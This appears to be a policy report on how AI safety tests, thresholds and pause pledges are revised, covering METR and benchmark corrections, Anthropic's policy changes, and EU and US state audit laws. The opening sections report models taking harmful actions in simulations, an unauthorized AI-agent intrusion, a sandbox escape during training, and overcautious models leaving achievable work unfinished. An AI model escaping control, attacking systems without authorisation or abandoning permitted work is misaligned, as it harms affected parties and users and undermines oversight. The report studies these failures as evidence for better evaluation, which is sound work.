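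Newer models do better when Anthropic recreates these situations. In a simulation based on the 15-system incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic replayed the UK AISI incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. These results suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually reckless. They are weaker evidence of how the newer models would behave on the real internet, because in the first simulation those models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

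OpenAI changed its view of what attackers can do. In its technical report, the company calls the Hugging Face intrusion the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. It also accepts that some early signs could have led to a faster response. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI treats the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

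OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the intrusion as unsafe. Those safeguards were not running at the time, so the incident can't confirm this. The escape during training on 20 September tested the report's plan for securing research systems 25 days after OpenAI published it. A prediction in August that the new measures would prevent such an escape would have been wrong.

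Developers should also score predictions about the opposite error, in which models are too cautious to be useful. In September Anthropic wrote that it no longer thought exercises in accepting impossible tasks had done much to make its models lazier. Two months later, in its tests, Mythos 5.2 left achievable programming work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1, according to the Russian report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). On open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions. An Anthropic spokesman said that overcaution might explain users' complaints about unfinished work, but that models without the latest training changes behaved this way too, so the cause is unclear. Sandbox escapes fell sharply with Mythos 5.2, so a developer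 that scored only its predictions about them would have recorded an improvement and missed the unfinished work.

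## Revising the standard when new results arrive

Results like these give a developer reasons to change its tests, thresholds and promises. Outsiders often can't tell whether a change corrects a mistake or makes it easier for the next model to pass. A standard therefore needs rules for how it can be revised, preferably written before anyone knows which models will benefit.

### Borrowing from living guidelines

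Panels update "living" medical guidelines whenever important evidence appears, instead of every few years. They usually reserve this effort for questions that affect decisions, where the evidence is uncertain and new studies are on the way. Tests of frontier models meet all three conditions.

In its living guideline on COVID-19 drugs, the World Health Organization at first recommended two antibody treatments for some patients. In September 2022 it advised strongly against both because laboratory studies suggested that they no longer worked against the variants then circulating, although the trials behind the first recommendation had not been wrong.

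Brundage and colleagues' proposal that audit conclusions lapse when their main assumptions fail would do the same for AI. The invented developer could build this rule into a revision procedure for its hacking test, as in this example with made-up figures:

| Part of the procedure | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fixed review | Every three months |
| Early review | An outside team scores at least five points higher, someone finds a fault in the tasks or grading, or a real attack contradicts the threat model |
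| Version number | 2.0 if the tasks or pass mark change, 1.1 if a correction changes published scores |
| Expiry | A finding lapses when an extortion group could get better tools than the testers used, and after twelve months in any case |
| Rescoring | Regrade stored transcripts and rerun at least three earlier models |
| Published reasons | What changed, who proposed and approved it, and which results it altered |

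A lapsed finding may still be true, but the developer can't cite it until someone has checked the assumption that failed. This is less wasteful than letting every result lapse with each release, as *AgentStripes* does. Under this rule, a slow uplift study could still count for a new model if there was good evidence that the new model was no more helpful than the one studied.

METR applied similar reasoning to its own trials of how much AI speeds up programmers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable". One reason is that many programmers now run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures their productivity.

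Reviews also have to be frequent. METR doubled the number of long tasks in its time-horizon tests in January 2026, but already described the new set as "nearly saturated" in its winter progress report. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### How METR revised its time horizons

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains the January revision. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing instructions, were easy to cheat on or had scoring errors. METR published old and new estimates side by side:

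| Model | Old time horizon, minutes | New time horizon, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, so progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, although no model had changed.

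METR had also switched to different testing software. To separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. The new software alone lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 from 289 to 270 minutes, so the increase to 320 came from the new tasks or from chance.

METR rescored only 14 of its 33 models. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the software, and others were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. A standard that requires rescoring would therefore have to make developers keep old models available to evaluators.

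The second revision, in March, corrected a statistical mistake. METR estimates a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, and *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR's code fitted both values to the results but penalised steep curves, a technique called regularisation. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and a curve that falls too slowly through them reaches 50% at too long a task length.

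METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty's effect lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It does not explain how the mistake was found. METR recalculated the horizons for all models and published a comparison.

METR then tried other defensible methods, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon was just under 12 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people would lower the horizon by roughly 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of this figure. Fitting different curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Most of these choices make recent models look less capable, so a developer that wanted a lower score could have adopted one and called it a correction. METR kept its published method and reported the alternatives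 separately.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps both versions available and lists each update by date, but the March correction did not get its own version number, so "Time Horizon 1.1" can refer to two different values for the same model. After both revisions, an example on the page still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, close to the version 1.0 figure.

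### Benchmarks with broken tasks

Benchmarks can have faults that are harder to repair. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to check models' solutions to 500 programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems.

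Those two faults distort scores in opposite directions, so nobody can correct old scores by adding a fixed amount. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and the research organisation Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, and judged about 30% of its 731 tasks broken. To rescore an earlier model on the remaining tasks, an outsider needs the model's result on each task, not only its total score.

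Epoch AI corrected its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, in June 2026. The new version addressed errors in 42% of all problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. When that tier came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version. The two scores are not directly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if the best model in 2025 had correctly solved another 42% of the original problems and been marked wrong because of faulty answers, its corrected score would have been only about 47%.

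Where auditors look for faults also affects the result. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified examined problems that models often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and miss those that were too lenient. The invented developer's model completed 96 of 400 moves and cleared the 30% mark. The next table shows what happens if 60 of its failures were on tasks that reject correct solutions and 40 of its successes were on tasks with leaked answers.

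| Tasks the developer removes | New score | Does the model clear the 30% mark? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 of 400 (24%) | Yes |
| The 60 that reject correct solutions | 96 of 340 (28%) | No, the result is inconclusive |
| The 40 with leaked answers | 56 of 360 (16%) | Yes |
| Both groups | 56 of 300 (19%) | Yes |

Every removal in the table is justified, but a developer that looked for only one kind of fault could still change the verdict or make the model look safer than it is. Auditors should check successes and failures equally, ideally without knowing how a removal would affect the score.

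### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A company can also revise its promises about how it will act on test results. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

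Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, made that commitment conditional on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the current conditions, which apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. It does not promise to pause when a close competitor has weak safeguards, although it says it remains free to do so.

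These conditions have mattered more since November, when Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Whether it has to delay may now depend on how far behind it believes its competitors are.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. In biology, for example, its models passed most quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

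Anthropic also doubted that one company alone could provide the safeguards its policy would require for more capable models. It cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the intent of the policy. It also argued that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

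The ambiguity of the thresholds is a good reason to improve them but a weak reason to drop the pause, because Anthropic had dealt with ambiguous results by adding safeguards as a precaution and could have continued to do so. The argument about competitors is stronger, because a pause that no one else joins might achieve little. But that argument depends on predicting how rivals would behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

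### Moving the goalposts or learning from experience

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. They called this "moving goalpost" and wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index recommends that Anthropic reverse the change to its pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This could have affected how severely they judged the companies, but Anthropic's own policies show that its pledge changed.

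OpenAI's 2025 framework had already allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. OpenAI has since added safety cases. Its training pauses in August and September 2026 show that a company with a weakened pledge may still pause, but customers and governments can't count on it to do so.

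Google DeepMind's revisions were also mixed. Its updated framework covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models, which the index counts as progress. The index also recommends that the company reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". Rating the framework only as stronger or weaker overall would hide one of these changes.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some have concluded such commitments are worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, argues that the policy was always open to revision. Earlier versions said that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The post concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

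The case for frequent revision of such policies predates this dispute. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that mature risk management for AI could take decades to develop, as it has in other industries. He thought it unrealistic to delay AI until then and dangerous to leave it unrestricted, so he wanted companies to release imperfect rules early, try them out and fix the problems they find, much as they do with software. He suggested that critics focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their rules and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them.

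Anthropic does well on the first of these measures, with five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, but less well on the second. It introduced a threshold for AI research in 2024, split it in two in 2025, and revised the definition again in April and July 2026. In the July changelog, Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Karnofsky's argument is persuasive for tests and thresholds, because nobody can define automated research well on the first attempt. It is less persuasive for the promise to pause, because a company can improve how it measures danger without changing what it has promised to do when it finds danger. Others also rely on that promise precisely because it may be hard to keep. If the company can withdraw it when it becomes harder to keep, the promise gives them little assurance, even if the company has good reasons.

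### Telling a correction from a lower bar

Even without knowing a company's motives for changing its standard, outsiders can check whether it named the trigger in advance, reported results under both the old and new rules, and had someone other than the party being judged approve the change.

A change that Anthropic made in 2025 shows why it matters what triggers a revision. On 14 May, it dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from the security standard for its more dangerous models, and it first applied that standard to a model later that month. Anthropic explained that the main danger was large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, which doesn't require stealing the model. That explanation may well be right, but the change came just before the standard took effect, so outsiders can't rule out that Anthropic made it because it couldn't meet the original version.

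If Anthropic had said earlier which findings would lead it to drop the requirement, outsiders could have checked for those findings. But nobody can list every future mistake, and METR could hardly have predicted its own regularisation error. A general rule to correct errors would cover such cases, if the evaluator publishes each error and its effect on every score.

Reporting a result under both the old and new rules can take little work. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that its threshold for AI research would not be met if progress stayed at a constant pace, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that other factors might be slowing research by as much as AI was speeding it up, so the trend might continue unchanged. The decision makes the threshold harder to reach in at least that situation. It probably made no difference to the August risk report, in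 which Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The report could have shown whether it did by adding a sentence that gave the result under both wordings.

Anthropic does less well on independent approval. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, but policy changes do not need its consent. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether changes to them were justified. OpenAI has a similar conflict of interest when it audits benchmarks its own models compete on. Another evaluator could confirm OpenAI's list of broken tasks before anyone uses that list to rescore models.

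Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for improving its safeguards, and says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it could not achieve it. Outsiders can check this promise more easily because Anthropic has to report missed goals in its risk reports and keeps old versions of the Roadmap online, so anyone can compare a missed goal with its replacement.

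## Laws and official standards on testing and audit

The European Union and some US states now have laws that apply to developers, who can't rewrite them as they can their own policies. Most of these laws require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but leave the developer to decide which tests to run and which result counts as a pass.

### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

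The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate such a model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. The testing can be internal or external. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

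Few standardised protocols for danger tests existed when the act became law, so the EU had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Until there is a formal European standard, developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the act, while others have to show compliance another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

The code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is not an artefact of the method), external validity (the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility (others can obtain the result again). Testers also have to match the elicitation that likely attackers could manage and minimise the risk of sandbagging. These rules would give the invented developer a reason to correct for having drawn its 400 attack moves from only 40 networks.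 But the code sets no minimum number of tasks and has no equivalent of the 30% pass mark. The developer defines its own risk tiers, which have to be measurable, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

The developer puts this explanation in a model report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer also includes random samples of inputs and outputs from its evaluations and describes the conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. The AI Office can therefore see material that the public system cards of 2025 left out, but the public gets at most a summary.

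By default, signatories also need qualified independent evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk. There are two exceptions:

- The new model is similarly safe or safer than one that has already been assessed. Among other conditions, it must not score higher on the relevant benchmarks by more than a negligible margin. Opus 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1 on many tests, so Anthropic could not use this exception for any risk to which those tests were relevant.
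- The developer searched early, for example through a public call, and found nobody qualified. It then has to take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception could become common. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. A developer that offered poor terms might also find no suitable evaluator available.

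Signatories review their frameworks at least once a year and update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They have to make these reviews and updates sooner if they have reason to think the framework or the argument in a report no longer holds. The Commission has to review the act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents. If they are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an ordinary interface or to the source code. If it finds a problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

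### Three state laws on frontier developers

US states have taken a lighter approach, based mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the first parts of Illinois' SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that all three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

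All three laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

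| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | Safety framework; a report with each new model; summaries of risk assessments | Much the same | Much the same, plus an annual audit |
| Who produces it | Developer | Developer | Developer and, from 2028, an independent auditor |
| Who may check it | State emergency office receives reports; Attorney General can sue | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General can sue | Auditor sees unredacted material; Attorney General can sue |
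| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Review | Framework yearly | Framework yearly | Framework and audit yearly |

Under SB 53, developers must describe how they set thresholds, assess risks and use third parties, and they must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can use a weak test and comply with the law if it describes the test honestly. If the invented developer published its score of 24 out of 100 and called it a pass, California could object only if the developer's framework had promised something stricter, such as a confidence interval entirely below 30%. A vague framework therefore gives the state fewer commitments to enforce.

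Laws in California and Illinois also require a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that dropped a promise to pause would have to explain why publicly, but it wouldn't need anyone's approval.

The penalties are small relative to a large developer's turnover. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million in Europe, but no more than $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states.

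### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.

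The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents the law requires the developer to publish. The developer can ban note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

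The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations, and assesses internal controls, including whether the staff in charge of safety have real authority. An auditor could discover that the invented developer had skipped a test that its framework promised. But according to Latham & Watkins's description of the law, the auditor doesn't have to judge whether a test supports the developer's conclusion. The main problem with Anthropic's staff survey was whether it supported the company's conclusion.

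Yearly audits are also infrequent compared with model releases. If a developer replaced its model every ten weeks, as Anthropic did with version 5.1, about five versions would appear between audits. Illinois requires risk summaries more often, with one on internal use due every quarter. An earlier version of the bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website also required the framework to cover models that get around oversight during internal use.

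Federal rules could eventually replace some of the Illinois requirements. A developer can comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead if the state's emergency agency has designated it substantially equivalent. The effect on the audit would depend on how strictly the agency interprets "substantially equivalent".

### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws about the people who conduct audits, though it does not require frontier developers to have one. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for recognising "independent verification organisations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls this a voluntary framework.

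Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency considers their expertise and independence, and develops procedures for suspending those that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. It must review the criteria "regularly", but the law sets no interval. Recognised organisations report each year on their methods and funding. Developers have some incentive to use these organisations because a court can consider an audit that followed a standard identified under the law, though the audit does not decide the case.

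According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the law would have had a state commission set a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", with criteria for assessing a system's safety, reliability and robustness. The final law omits both standards, which would have given auditors a common basis for judging AI systems, though not a way to grade individual pieces of evidence.

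AB 1405 regulates auditors more directly. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so it might not cover a test of whether a model can carry out an attack. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also requires auditors to explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate or valid.

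AB 1405 requires auditors to report anything within the scope that they didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. This is the law's most useful provision for readers of an audit because it gives them some of the information they need to tell a limited check from a deep one. However, the law has no equivalent of the four assurance levels. The report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

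Auditors may not audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They may not assign anyone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, or take on an audit if a business relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This last rule might have affected a partnership that Anthropic announced in mid-September. NPR reports that the consulting firm Accenture was to provide embedded evaluators, although it already works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses.

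The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking these rules, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants can follow their own professional standards instead of some of the rules.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, three weeks after California's governor signed these laws, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

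This pledge nominally covers more companies than the embedded evaluators of autumn 2026 did. But the companies produce the evidence, and the accord carries no legal penalty if they produce too little or ignore the evaluator's findings. A company that skipped an audit under the accord would mainly risk embarrassment, whereas the Illinois Attorney General can sue a company that skips its audit there in 2028.

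### NIST and ISO/IEC

When a law refers to "best practices" or "the state of the art", someone has to define them. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that writes voluntary guidance, does much of this work. NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposes a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specifications, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. Testing is one method of evaluation and follows a strict, repeatable procedure.

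NIST plans to hand its draft to the American committee that takes part in SC 42, a joint AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. After that, NIST would have no more influence than any other contributor. A copy of NIST's project page from August 2026 still listed the testing standard as a draft outline, 17 months after the project began.

NIST's outline prescribes a process in which organisations would define their objectives, derive requirements from them and choose suitable methods. NIST leaves out specific technical requirements because it thinks the field is changing too fast. It warns that results apply only for a limited time, that many findings will be probabilities, and that evaluators can't assess some properties rigorously enough for high assurance. These warnings would help someone grade evidence, but the outline doesn't define any grades.

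A second NIST document, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), takes a similar approach. NIST released it as a draft on 7 August, with comments due by 6 October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own assessments. Two developers could therefore follow it and produce tests that are not comparable.

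SC 42 is also working on its own series about testing AI. One part, a draft technical specification from ISO/IEC (2025), covers methods including mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour, simulation, and evaluation by means such as statistical analysis and benchmarks. The draft does not specify a single approach for all systems. Its section on simulation is about machines such as self-driving cars, which are very different from a language model that might help with an attack. National members voted on the draft between July and September 2025, but it went back to the committee in October and was still unpublished in April 2026.

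None of these documents grades evidence. The most detailed official advice on running tests comes from the international network of government institutes, but it also doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

### Law or faster-moving standards

Supporters of legal requirements point to how little power evaluators have. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. He wants laws to require third-party evaluations and specify their extent. The Illinois law meets only part of this demand, because it requires an audit of compliance but no outside test of a model before release.

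The evaluation of Astra supports Kokotajlo's argument. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test the model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule but got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio could disclose the shortfall under that standard, but it could not require OpenAI to delay the release.

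Others prefer to leave the content of tests to bodies that can revise it more easily. In its comments on NIST's outline, Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents the developers, supported international standards with separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models. It compared such models with software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, whose inputs, outputs and risks are well understood, so it is fairly easy to specify what to test. Nobody can list in advance everything a frontier model might do. The Forum recommended drawing on its own reports about testing practices, which would give developers considerable influence over how others judge them.

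Opponents of regulation can also cite the field's immaturity as an argument against any rule. Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings, reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 as "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors. But standards bodies are also waiting for the field to mature, and auditors who never have to defend their methods have less reason to improve them. AB 1405 partly avoids this problem by requiring auditors to follow recognised standards only where suitable ones exist.

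Formal standards bodies have so far been no faster than legislatures. California, New York and Illinois all passed their frontier AI laws while NIST's testing standard remained an outline. Evaluators and researchers have worked faster, producing AEF-1 and the STREAM reporting criteria, but they can't compel anyone to use them.

A pass mark written into law in 2025 might already be useless, because models soon become too capable for the tests and some benchmarks turn out to have broken tasks. Legislators could have an independent body update the tests and pass marks on a set schedule. The law itself could set a minimum testing time and a deadline for responding to findings, and require access to records and publication, because these requirements depend much less on what the latest model can do. SB 813 has part of this structure, but it sets no minimum testing time and doesn't require developers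 to take part. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, expects later audit requirements to build on California's two laws.

It will be hard to tell whether these rules work. In a report commissioned by NIST, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) finds no formal or shared method for measuring how standards affect innovation and trust. She recommends deciding what to measure before a standard takes effect and comparing those it affects with a group it doesn't affect. Such a group will be hard to find for the Illinois audit, because the few large developers that operate there will all become subject to it at about the same time. Researchers could still record how often developers act on outside findings before 2028 and see whether that changes afterwards.
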